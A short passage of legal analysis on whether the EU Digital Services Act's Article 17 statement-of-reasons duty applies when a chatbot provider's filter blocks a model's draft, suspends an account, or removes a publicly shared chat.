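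The Act requires more than a bare flag, but it doesn't oblige a platform to publish scores or explain how to get past its filters. It also exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content (spam). Lawmakers presumably saw that detailed reasons would help spammers adapt, so they accepted a version of the argument about probing for spam but rejected it as a general rule.

Article 17 probably doesn't apply to a filter that rejects a model's draft. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request, but the model wrote the draft and no user asked for it to be stored. Saved chats complicate this, since a chatbot provider stores what users type. But when a filter blocks an answer, the user can still read the prompt, so the provider hasn't restricted access to it. An account suspension is a closer fit, because Article 17 also covers suspensions for illegal content or breaches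 of the terms.

The duty would apply more clearly if a user published a chat through a public link and the provider took the page down for breaking its rules. The provider would then probably owe the user reasons for the removal, but Article 17 would not require it to give reasons for a draft that its filter had rejected during the chat.
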